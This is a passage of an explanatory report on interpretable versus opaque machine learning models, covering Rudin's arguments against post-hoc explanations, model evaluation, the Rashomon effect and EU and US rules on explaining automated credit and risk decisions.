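# Inherently interpretable and opaque learned models, and how to check them before deployment

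## How training produces functions that people can or cannot follow

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples. To predict which loans will be repaid, for instance, a programmer runs a training procedure on records of past loans instead of writing the rules by hand. The procedure returns a function, called the learned model, that turns facts about an applicant into a prediction. Lenders use learned models to score credit, hospitals use them to estimate the risk of a disease, and American courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Some learned models are short enough to write on an index card, while others are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and no one can trace how those numbers combine to produce a given output.

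Researchers disagree about what could justify trusting a model before it goes into use. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can follow from input to output. Others would keep the opaque model and explain its predictions afterwards, test it, prove that it has certain properties, or study its internal workings. The disagreement starts from the fact that training is a search through a set of possible functions, and the result depends on which functions the set includes.

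### Learning as a search

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out the standard account. An analyst chooses a model class F, meaning the collection of functions that the search may return: every list of up to five if-then rules, for example, or every neural network of a given shape. The analyst also chooses a loss, a number for how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. A procedure then looks through F for a function f with a low average loss on the n examples at hand,

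L(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ stands for the facts about example i and yᵢ for what happened.

Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 past loans (the data here are invented), five of which look like this:

| Income | Debts as share of income | Late payments, last two years | Years in job | Defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 22% | 0 | 6 | no |
| 27,000 | 48% | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 35,000 | 44% | 0 | 9 | no |
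| 58,000 | 31% | 4 | 3 | no |
| 35,000 | 44% | 0 | 9 | yes |

These data are tabular, meaning that they are arranged in rows and columns and each column has a meaning. Two of the borrowers have the same values in all four columns, but only one of them defaulted. No function of these columns can predict both outcomes correctly. A problem like this, where the same inputs can have different outcomes, is called noisy.

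The obvious loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Minimising it directly is computationally hard even when F contains only linear rules, so most procedures minimise a substitute. For models that output a probability, a common choice is the logistic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that puts a borrower's risk of default at 25% has a loss of 0.29 if the borrower repays and 1.39 if not.

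### Five functions from one data set

A new applicant has an income of 32,000, debts at 45% of income, one late payment and three years in the job. The lender's next step depends on which F the analyst picked.

If F is the class of short rule lists, training might return this:

- if there are three or more late payments, predict default;
- otherwise, if debts exceed 40% of income and the applicant has under two years in the job, predict default;
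- otherwise, predict repayment.

The applicant falls through to the last line and gets the loan. A loan officer could learn the whole model in a minute.

A points score is nearly as small as a rule list. For example, one might give two points for each late payment, three for debts above 40% of income, one for less than two years in the job and one for an income under 25,000. A printed table then converts the total into a risk. The applicant has five points, which the table converts to a risk of 22%. A lender that refuses everyone above 20% would reject this applicant, who got the loan under the rule list.

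An additive model replaces the points with curves. It has one curve per feature, known as a shape function, and adds up their heights:

log-odds of default = −2.2 + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(late payments) + f₄(years in job).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. For this applicant, the curves might give +0.1, +0.6, +0.5 and −0.1, bringing the total to −1.1, or a 25% risk of default. The entire model is four graphs and a constant, so although few people could do the calculation in their heads, a credit expert can look at the debt curve and object that it dips where it should rise.

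Boosting builds an ensemble of small decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests that end in a number, and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Three hundred trees, each three tests deep, contain up to 2,100 tests and 2,400 end points, or leaves. Scoring one applicant takes 900 tests and a sum of 300 numbers. Each test is easy to understand, such as whether debts exceed 43% of income, but nobody can tell by reading the trees how the risk changes as debts rise, because the answer depends on the other three features in ways spread over hundreds of trees. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that limiting each tree to a single test solves this problem. The boosting procedure stays the same, but the class of functions it can produce is more restricted. Each tree now involves only one feature, so all the trees that test debts add up to one debt curve,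 and the ensemble becomes something like an additive model.

A small neural network for the same task might have two layers of 64 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Training sets 4,545 numbers in this network, and a prediction for one applicant takes 4,416 multiplications. Even in the first layer, every unit mixes income with late payments and job tenure, so what a unit measures has no everyday name. In larger networks, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*.

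An analyst who wants a readable result can write that wish into the search. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the general form: minimise

L(f) + C × penalty(f), subject to a constraint on f,

where the penalty grows as f gets harder to understand and C sets how much accuracy the analyst would give up for a simpler function. If the loss counts mistakes and C is 0.005 per rule, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than one loan in 200. Solving such problems can be much harder for a computer than training an opaque model. The right penalty also varies with the field. For tabular data it usually favours few features, whereas a classifier of photographs that used only a handful of pixels would be no easier to understand for it.

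### What it means to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers use "interpretable" to mean several different things, so it is not enough to say that the rule list, the points score and the additive model are interpretable and the other two are not. Lipton distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, number and calculation has a meaning a person can state. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure rather than the model it produces. It means that people understand how the search behaves and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

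In a balanced decision tree with 5,000 leaves, each applicant passes through about 13 tests, and a clerk could follow that path and write down the reason for the decision. But nobody could take in all 4,999 tests in the tree. Lipton suggested splitting simulatability in two for this reason, with one version based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. A rejected applicant can get a full explanation of the decision, while a regulator who wants to know how the tree treats young borrowers in general is not much better off than with an ensemble. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

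A linear model with 10,000 unnamed inputs has algorithmic transparency, because the mathematics of fitting it is well understood, but people still cannot follow the model. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. 10,000 multiplications are too many to do by hand, and nobody can tell what a weight of 0.3 on "input 6,412" represents. Naming the inputs would help only partly, because each weight also depends on which other inputs are included. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

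*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The points score above is easy to follow, but it would be a black box under this definition if the lender bought it from a company that kept the points secret. A well-known secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, whose formula only its makers know. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does not make the model simpler, so an applicant given all 4,545 weights of the small network still could not follow how it reached a decision.

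This report uses "interpretable" roughly as Rudin does, for a model whose form is constrained so that people in its field can understand how it reaches its outputs. Rudin offers this as a working definition and does not think an all-purpose one is possible. Under this definition, interpretability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader.

An interpretable model also differs from an explained one. Suppose the lender keeps the 300-tree ensemble and, after training, has an analyst fit a tree with four leaves to the ensemble's predictions. This small tree is a post-hoc explanation. It may agree with the ensemble on 94 applicants in 100, but the lender still runs the ensemble, and for the other six applicants the explanation is wrong about what the ensemble predicts. Even where the two agree, the tree may use different features. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what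 the model computes. Faithfulness is hardly an issue for the rule list, because the description and the model are the same thing. The line between interpretable and explained models is not perfectly sharp. *Methods Overview* mentions logistic regression, a linear model for the log-odds that most people would call interpretable, but whose coefficients still need converting after training before anyone can read them as odds.

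### Measuring how well a model predicts

A function that only memorised the 2,000 loans would have a very low loss on them but might be useless for the next applicant. Analysts therefore split the data into three parts. They fit candidate functions to the training data and use the validation data to choose among them, for example between trees of different depths. They use the test data only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases.

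In the 1970s, the statistician Leo Breiman worked on forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. His team fitted its equations to five years of data and tested them on the following two. The false alarm rate was too high and the project failed, but the test data revealed the problem before the public received any forecasts.

A test set gives less protection the more often it is reused. The University of Cambridge's course handbook *Dataset splitting* gives the example of a student whose method scores 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for a rival. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, then keeps experimenting and reports 77% after eight experiments. With only 100 items, a method whose true accuracy is 65% can score anywhere from about 55% to 75% by chance, so part of the gain may come from picking the best of several chance results.

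The usual measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk is the AUC. For loans, this is the area under a curve that plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. It equals the share of pairs, each made up of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, in which the model gave the defaulter the higher risk. If 60 of 400 test loans ended in default, there are 60 × 340 = 20,400 such pairs, and a model that ranks 16,320 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.8. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

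The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks cases, so it does not show whether the model's probability estimates are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. If all its estimates were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Two models with the same AUC can also catch different shares of the true cases at the same false-alarm rate. In an example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, one model catches 80% and the other only 50% when false alarms are limited to 10%. The AUC also depends on which cases are in the sample, and Rudin and colleagues describe a model for fertility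 treatment whose AUC was inflated because the sample contained many obvious cases.

A test set drawn at random from the lender's old records will resemble the training data, but next year's applicants may not. A difference between the cases used to build and test a model and the cases it is later used on is called a distribution shift. The applicants may change, as when the lender opens branches in a poorer region. The link between features and outcome may also change, as when a recession makes a debt load of 40% more dangerous. The model can also cause a shift by changing how borrowers behave. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason, but Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This raises their scores without making them more able to repay.

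Testing a model on data from another place or time, which medical researchers call external validation, partly addresses this problem by detecting shifts that have already happened somewhere. ADNEX's developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested the model on 894 women recruited from 2015 to 2019.

### Two cultures and many good models

Nothing in the use of a test set depends on what the function looks like inside. Today that seems natural. It was a minority view among statisticians when Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures in the profession. Members of the first, by Breiman's estimate 98% of statisticians, begin by assuming how nature produced the data, typically through an equation such as

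y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + random noise,

then estimate the b's and read conclusions off them. The other 2% treat nature's mechanism as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on test data. (The "black box" in Breiman's essay is nature; later writers mean the fitted model.) Breiman sided with the minority. If the assumed equation is a poor imitation of nature, conclusions drawn from it are about the equation and may be false of the world, and statisticians often did not check.

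Practice has since shifted toward neural networks. Recht went through Breiman's list of consulting problems with a graduate seminar and found that the students assumed one would use a neural network (*Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, 2026).

Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which combine the votes of many randomised trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Using a forest instead of a single tree reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters of the alphabet and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect,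 and the Occam Dilemma*, rejects this advice for most noisy tabular problems.

Both sides have since used the same essay's observation that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear equation, and usually many of the best-fitting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Dropping a random 2–3% of the training data could also produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error, and training one small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions that were about equally good. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts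 of one crime.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the effect into a definition. The Rashomon set contains every function in the class whose loss on the training data is within a margin θ of the lowest:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

where f* is the function in F with the lowest loss. If the best rule list is wrong about 14% of the loans and θ is 0.01, the set holds every rule list that is wrong about at most 15%. F can also be a mixed collection, so that rule lists and points scores belong to one set. What counts as "equally good" is thus partly the analyst's decision, through F, the loss and θ.

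The models in the set can disagree about individuals, as the rule list and the points score did about the applicant with one late payment. If both models make the same number of mistakes overall, accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either, yet the choice determines whether that applicant gets the loan. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes such disagreement as prevalent in noisy tasks such as predicting re-offending. Having several models to choose from is also useful, because one can search the set for a model that discriminates less or, as Semenova and colleagues stress, one that people can follow.

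Listing every model in the set is difficult. It is generally intractable for neural networks, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), so researchers use the near-best networks that their own training runs happen to reach. It is more feasible for decision trees, although one set in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) had roughly two million members. A small but varied sample of models came close to reproducing that set's measure of how many individuals get conflicting predictions, so a lender who only wants to know which applicants get them may not need the full set.

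### What a reviewer can examine

Accuracy on past data does not determine which model to use or how well it will perform on new cases, so a reviewer has reason to check further before a model is deployed. If the formula is short, the reviewer can read it and notice, for instance, that the rule list ignores income. The reviewer can use post-hoc explanations for the ensemble, but these may not be faithful to the model. The reviewer can also try any model on test loans or on pairs of made-up applicants who differ in a single respect.

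Testing covers only the cases tested. To cover the rest, the reviewer needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the model must or must not do, and a proof that the model meets it. An example of a specification is "One more late payment never lowers the estimated risk." The reviewer can easily see that the points score meets it, because each late payment adds two points. For the network, someone has to show that it holds for every combination of the four inputs.

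The reviewer can also try to work out what the network's units and weights represent. Recht doubts that this reveals much, and compares it to trying to understand a book from the bits of its zip file. All these methods require access to the model itself. If the model is a trade secret, an outsider can examine only how it behaves on the queries the owner answers.

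## The case for using only models that people can follow

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models to help make decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit, instead of using opaque models and then explaining their predictions. Much of her case rests on the difference between an opaque model and any post-hoc explanation of it.

Rudin argues that in high-stakes problems, such as medical diagnosis, people usually don't have to give up much accuracy to use a model they can follow. Where the columns of the data have a clear meaning, she says, a carefully built interpretable model tends to predict about as well as an opaque one, partly because if many models predict well on a data set, at least one of them is probably simple. Other researchers dispute this. Even if she is right, this shows only that giving up the opaque model would sacrifice little accuracy, so she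 adds four objections to keeping it.

### Explanations that are wrong or incomplete

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" for some inputs. If a short explanation matched the lender's 300-tree ensemble on every possible applicant, the lender could delete the ensemble and use the explanation as the model. So if the ensemble is still needed, the explanation must differ from it for some applicants.

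An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Rudin argues that people who cannot tell whether a given explanation is correct cannot trust it, and therefore cannot trust the model either. Both inferences are weaker than the initial claim about errors. Anyone with access to the model and the explanation can run both on a particular applicant and check whether they give the same answer. A bad explanation is also not evidence that the model predicts badly.

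In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) see good reasons to prefer interpretable models in the courts, because opacity makes it hard to determine whether a decision was fair, and because the people affected may have a right to know the reasons for it. For black hole imaging, however, they defend the view that people can establish a method's reliability without knowing how it works, as they do with instruments such as microscopes. On this view, astronomers could trust an opaque program that reconstructs the images if other methods gave them independent checks on its results.

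An explanation can also match the opaque model's outputs for the wrong reasons, and comparing the two models' outputs will not reveal this. Rudin finds this error in a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a re-arrest score whose formula is secret. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Race helped to predict the scores even after the model allowed for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

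Rudin replies that this was true of ProPublica's model, not necessarily of COMPAS. Suppose that the true formula ignores race, and that its scores rise steeply as age falls below 25 but are flat above that age. A linear model cannot fit this bend, so it scores the youngest defendants too low. If black defendants in the sample are younger on average, a linear model that includes race will use race to correct part of this error. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot confirm this while the formula is secret.

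Rudin argues that people should not infer what a formula contains from a model that imitates it. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations". Her criticism does not affect ProPublica's better-known finding that, among defendants who were not re-arrested, black defendants were much more likely than white ones to have been rated higher risk. That finding compares scores with outcomes, so it does not depend on what the formula contains.

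Rudin's dilemma does not cover every kind of explanation. She describes a credit model that refuses applicants who meet any of hundreds of conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades" (a trade is a credit account). Nobody could take in the whole list, but each condition an applicant meets is a complete and correct reason for the refusal. So an explanation of one decision can be perfectly faithful without being able to replace the model.

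The next objection is that even a correct explanation may leave out how the model uses its information. Rudin's example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of a photograph that mattered most to a network's output. For one photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps show which parts of the photograph mattered, but not how the network used them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which can make a network look sensible even if it is always wrong.

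Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, describe a version of this problem in lending. A bank tells an applicant that factors A and B were important in its decision. The applicant does not learn how the bank used them or whether other factors mattered too, and cannot judge how good the explanation is.

### Facts outside the model and errors in its inputs

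People who use a risk score often have information that the model does not use. A judge may know that the circumstances of a crime were much worse than the charge suggests. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine it with the score themselves. She suspects that many of them do not know this. If the formula were public, they could see that it leaves out the seriousness of the crime.

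A loan officer using the lender's points score learns that an applicant is about to inherit a house. None of the score's four inputs concerns property, so the officer knows that the total does not already include the inheritance. With an opaque model that uses hundreds of inputs, some related to family wealth, the officer might count the inheritance twice. The officer still cannot work out from the points score how far to lower the risk. Rudin's objection is therefore convincing about whether to adjust a prediction, but less so about how much to adjust it.

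Her last objection concerns mistakes in the inputs. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, by Rudin's count, and staff enter them in a survey by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73,

so about 73% of the forms contain a mistake. For a score with five inputs the figure is 4.9%. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms and sometimes determine the outcome of bail decisions, which means that two people with identical histories can receive different treatment by chance.

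This calculation depends on the length of the form and has little to do with opacity. The small neural network in the loan example has only four inputs, so fewer than 4% of its forms would contain an error. A wrong entry will probably change the total on a form with five entries, but may barely change it on a form with 130. Opacity matters more when somebody tries to catch the mistake. A defendant who can see that a score adds a point for two or more prior arrests can object that they had only one. Rudin adds that when an opaque model is paired with a second model that explains it, an analyst investigating a strange prediction has to troubleshoot both, because the fault may lie in either.

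COMPAS is an unusual opaque model. Experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of a three-rule list, based on age, sex and prior offences, that the CORELS algorithm produced. The case is strong evidence against paying for a secret formula when a public one does as well, but it provides little evidence about models that are opaque because they are complicated.

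### What readable models revealed in New York

Rudin came to this position through work on New York's electricity grid. The power company Con Edison wanted to predict which manholes would have serious failures, so that it could repair them first. The data included free-text trouble tickets, records of cables laid in the nineteenth century and reports from a new inspection programme. On a fixed version of this data set, Rudin writes, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large gains came from correcting the data. Her team looked at what a readable model had learned, found errors and false assumptions about how the data had been produced, fixed them and trained again. The most accurate models the team found were simple ones developed this way.

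Rudin gave a blunter account in an interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). Her first attempt, with an opaque model, was "a disaster" because it led her to recommend repairs that made no sense. When she showed Con Edison's engineers simple models instead, they could say what was wrong with the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above what the opaque models had achieved. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a keynote she gave, describes the opaque models as highly accurate on paper but impossible to troubleshoot.

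She does not report in any of these accounts how an opaque model performed on the corrected data. The case is therefore good evidence that readable models help experts find faults in data, which is valuable because real organisations rarely have clean data. It is weaker evidence that the final model also had to be readable, because a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the result.

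Rudin uses the air-quality company BreezoMeter as an example of what happens when outsiders cannot inspect a model. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed estimates from the company's proprietary machine learning model. The estimates rated the air as good and ideal for outdoor activities, but several other models rated it as dangerously bad, and people found their cars covered in ash. Rudin writes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have been reliable, and that the public will never learn what went wrong with BreezoMeter's model.

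People noticed this failure without seeing the formula, by comparing the model's output with other measurements and with the ash on their cars. They could not find the cause, however, because the formula was secret. An interpretable model with the same gap in its data might have made the same error, but outsiders would have had a better chance of explaining it and predicting when it would happen again.

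Rudin also concedes that post-hoc explanations can expose some errors. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that their network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin comments that either an interpretable model or an explained one would have revealed this. An explanation may therefore help people find a serious error even if it is too crude to justify a decision.

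### Expert labour, gaming and profit

Interpretable models take work to build because somebody has to decide what "interpretable" should mean in the given field, construct meaningful features and solve a harder optimisation problem. Rudin accepts this and admits that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it, but she argues that for high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that interpretability reduces efficiency even if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

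Some of this work has become easier since 2019, because newer algorithms can produce small trees and scoring systems within minutes. But Rudin and colleagues report that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get, since they can see its flaws. Each correction used to require the analyst to reformulate the problem and train again. Rudin and colleagues now recommend computing the whole Rashomon set, or a large sample of it, and letting experts browse it for a model they can accept. A bank or court would still have to employ people who can judge the models.

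Defenders of secrecy argue that people would game a public formula. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed, because actions that improve a credit score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. That standard is hard to meet, because an input can predict repayment without causing it. In Lipton's example, borrowers improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits. Rudin herself notes that purely predictive models, such as those for re-arrest, do not represent how outcomes come about. A designer who wants a score that nobody can game must therefore use inputs that either cause the outcome or are hard to change, such as age and past convictions, and may lose some accuracy. Gaming is a serious objection to publishing credit formulas, but much less so in criminal justice.

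Rudin considers profit the most serious obstacle to using interpretable models. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers could copy the formula onto a card. It also has an incentive to make a secret model complicated, since outsiders can more easily reconstruct a simple one from its outputs. The company does not suffer from its errors, while a prisoner may suffer for years if a mistyped form leads to an excessively long sentence. Rudin compares this to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She sees policy as the only solution. In her AIhub interview, she still described interpretable models as harder to sell.

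### How far the claim reaches

Rudin now defends a narrower position than the slogan "stop explaining black box models" suggests. Rudin and colleagues propose interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, particularly where outcomes are noisy and where interpretable models have done well on similar problems. Their standard example is predicting re-offending. They allow three exceptions: models that are 100% accurate, such as some that detect lesions in medical images; tasks where nobody needs a reason, such as outlining an organ in a scan; and cases where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

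The exception for perfectly accurate models is hard to apply before deployment. A model can be right on every image in a test set and still fail on images from a new scanner, so a hospital would need another check to know whether the exception applies.

In the AIhub interview, Rudin also accepts opaque models for advertising and other uses where errors matter little, and for work that a person can correct afterwards. She says researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they do not yet know what interpretability would mean for such models. These models fall under the exception for cases with no practical alternative. Rudin therefore offers a hospital no interpretable replacement for a language model that summarises patient records, although her argument might lead the hospital to question using one to predict who will be readmitted.

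Another problem is that Rudin's definition of interpretability is flexible. It covers a spectrum from models that show how all their variables work together to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose output must rise whenever one particular input rises. A neural network with only one such constraint would sit at the lightly constrained end. If that network counts as interpretable, the claim that interpretable models match opaque ones is almost trivial. If only short rule lists and points scores count, the claim is bold and probably false on some data sets. Someone who can choose the definition after seeing the results can therefore always defend the claim.

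Rudin points out that measures of accuracy vary by field just as much as measures of interpretability, and nobody thinks this makes accuracy meaningless. That is a fair reply as long as researchers treat the two the same way. They normally choose a measure of accuracy, such as AUC, before comparing models. To test Rudin's claim, they would also have to decide in advance what counts as interpretable for the task and how small a difference in accuracy must be to count as no difference.

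Rudin's recent work on mammograms shows why a small difference in performance can matter. INFORMS recounts that a widely used opaque model could predict breast cancer years in advance without showing why a patient was at risk. Rudin's team discovered that it relied heavily on asymmetry between the left and right breasts, which doctors had not recognised as a predictor. The team then built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well. Whether that is good enough is a medical question, and a patient whose cancer only the opaque model would catch might answer it differently from a doctor who needs to understand the warning. The case also qualifies Rudin's argument that interpretable models can find the same hidden patterns as opaque ones, because the researchers found this pattern by studying an opaque model before they built an interpretable one that used it.

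### Two proposals and the rules now in force

One of Rudin's two policy proposals would ban the deployment of opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling an opaque model in such a case could count as false advertising. Developers of interpretable models could release their work to the public and receive a lump sum to replace the lost licence income. Rudin concedes that too broad a ban might drive companies away from areas where machine learning could help.

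The other proposal would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to publish how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators and customers could then judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the opacity, and the organisation would at least have to try interpretable methods.

A ban would require someone to show that an equally good interpretable model exists, and a failed search does not prove that there is none. The reporting duty avoids this problem but leaves the search to a company that may want it to fail. Rudin notes that academic researchers tend to tune competing methods less carefully than their own, and a vendor would have a stronger motive to do the same. She relies on the threat of public criticism to keep companies honest. An independent body that ran the comparison on the same data would be a better safeguard.

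No law or guidance discussed below contains either proposal. European law instead gives people a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, the people affected may generally express a view and contest them. In 2019 Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation under these rules had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

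The EU's Court of Justice answered part of this question on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment. According to the full judgment, available on BAILII, the company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to her rejection. This looks like the kind of unfaithful explanation that Rudin warned about.

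The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An explanation that misdescribes the model would therefore seem to break the law. A company must explain its procedure even if the calculation is complex, and the Court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Publishing the 4,545 weights of the lender's small network would therefore not meet the requirement. A short points score might, although the Court did not consider one.

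According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU suggested that one option is to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and Rudin argues it generally does not suffice for high-stakes decisions. A loan applicant might have qualified either with $5,000 less debt and higher savings or with a job paying $500 more a week. The useful explanation is the one the applicant can most easily act on, but the lender does not know which that is, and the applicant may misjudge it too. Even an accurate counterfactual can leave out most of what the model does.

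Under the Court's compromise on secrecy, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her score on each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not require that much, so someone in her position may have to rely on an official to confirm that an explanation is faithful.

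The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit assessment. Providers must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev) notes that this request goes to the organisation using the system, not to the provider. A provider can meet these duties with an opaque model and need not report how an interpretable one would have performed.

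Most of the duties are not yet in force. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was postponed, according to *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*. The right therefore probably has little practical effect until that definition applies.

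The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Smaller companies may submit simplified documentation. A separate rule requires systems that generate text, images or sound to mark their output as artificial, though this does not help people follow a model. The amendment gave such systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with that rule if they were on the market before 2 August 2026.

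In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. A lender that uses the points score can read the reasons directly from the points. The applicant who reached five points got three for debts above 40% of income and two for a late payment. A lender that uses the 300-tree ensemble needs a post-hoc method to select the reasons. The rule permits this, but Rudin's doubts about whether such explanations are faithful to the model then apply to every rejection letter.

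American bank regulators come closest to the reporting duty, but they only offer advice. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats complexity as a source of risk. It mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as practical ways to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. It also says that banks that buy a model should seek to understand its design, even if the vendor withholds the code.

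A bank that followed this advice might well compare its ensemble with a points score, but it would not have to publish the result or switch to the simpler model. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI. The regulators also say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.

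## How accurate interpretable models are computed

A bank that compares its ensemble with a points score, as the American regulators suggest, learns little if the points score is poor. An analyst who chooses the points by hand, or takes a shortcut when searching for them, may get a score much less accurate than the best one of the same size, and then blame interpretability for the difference. Much of the research behind Rudin's position is therefore about how to compute the most accurate model that people can still read.

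### Searching every rule list or tree

The usual way to grow a decision tree is greedy. CART, a popular algorithm from 1984, picks the test that best separates the outcomes, repeats this within each branch, and then prunes branches that add little. It never goes back to replace an early test. Suppose borrowers default mainly when exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition alone separates defaulters from other borrowers, so CART may begin with a less useful test and never find the pair.

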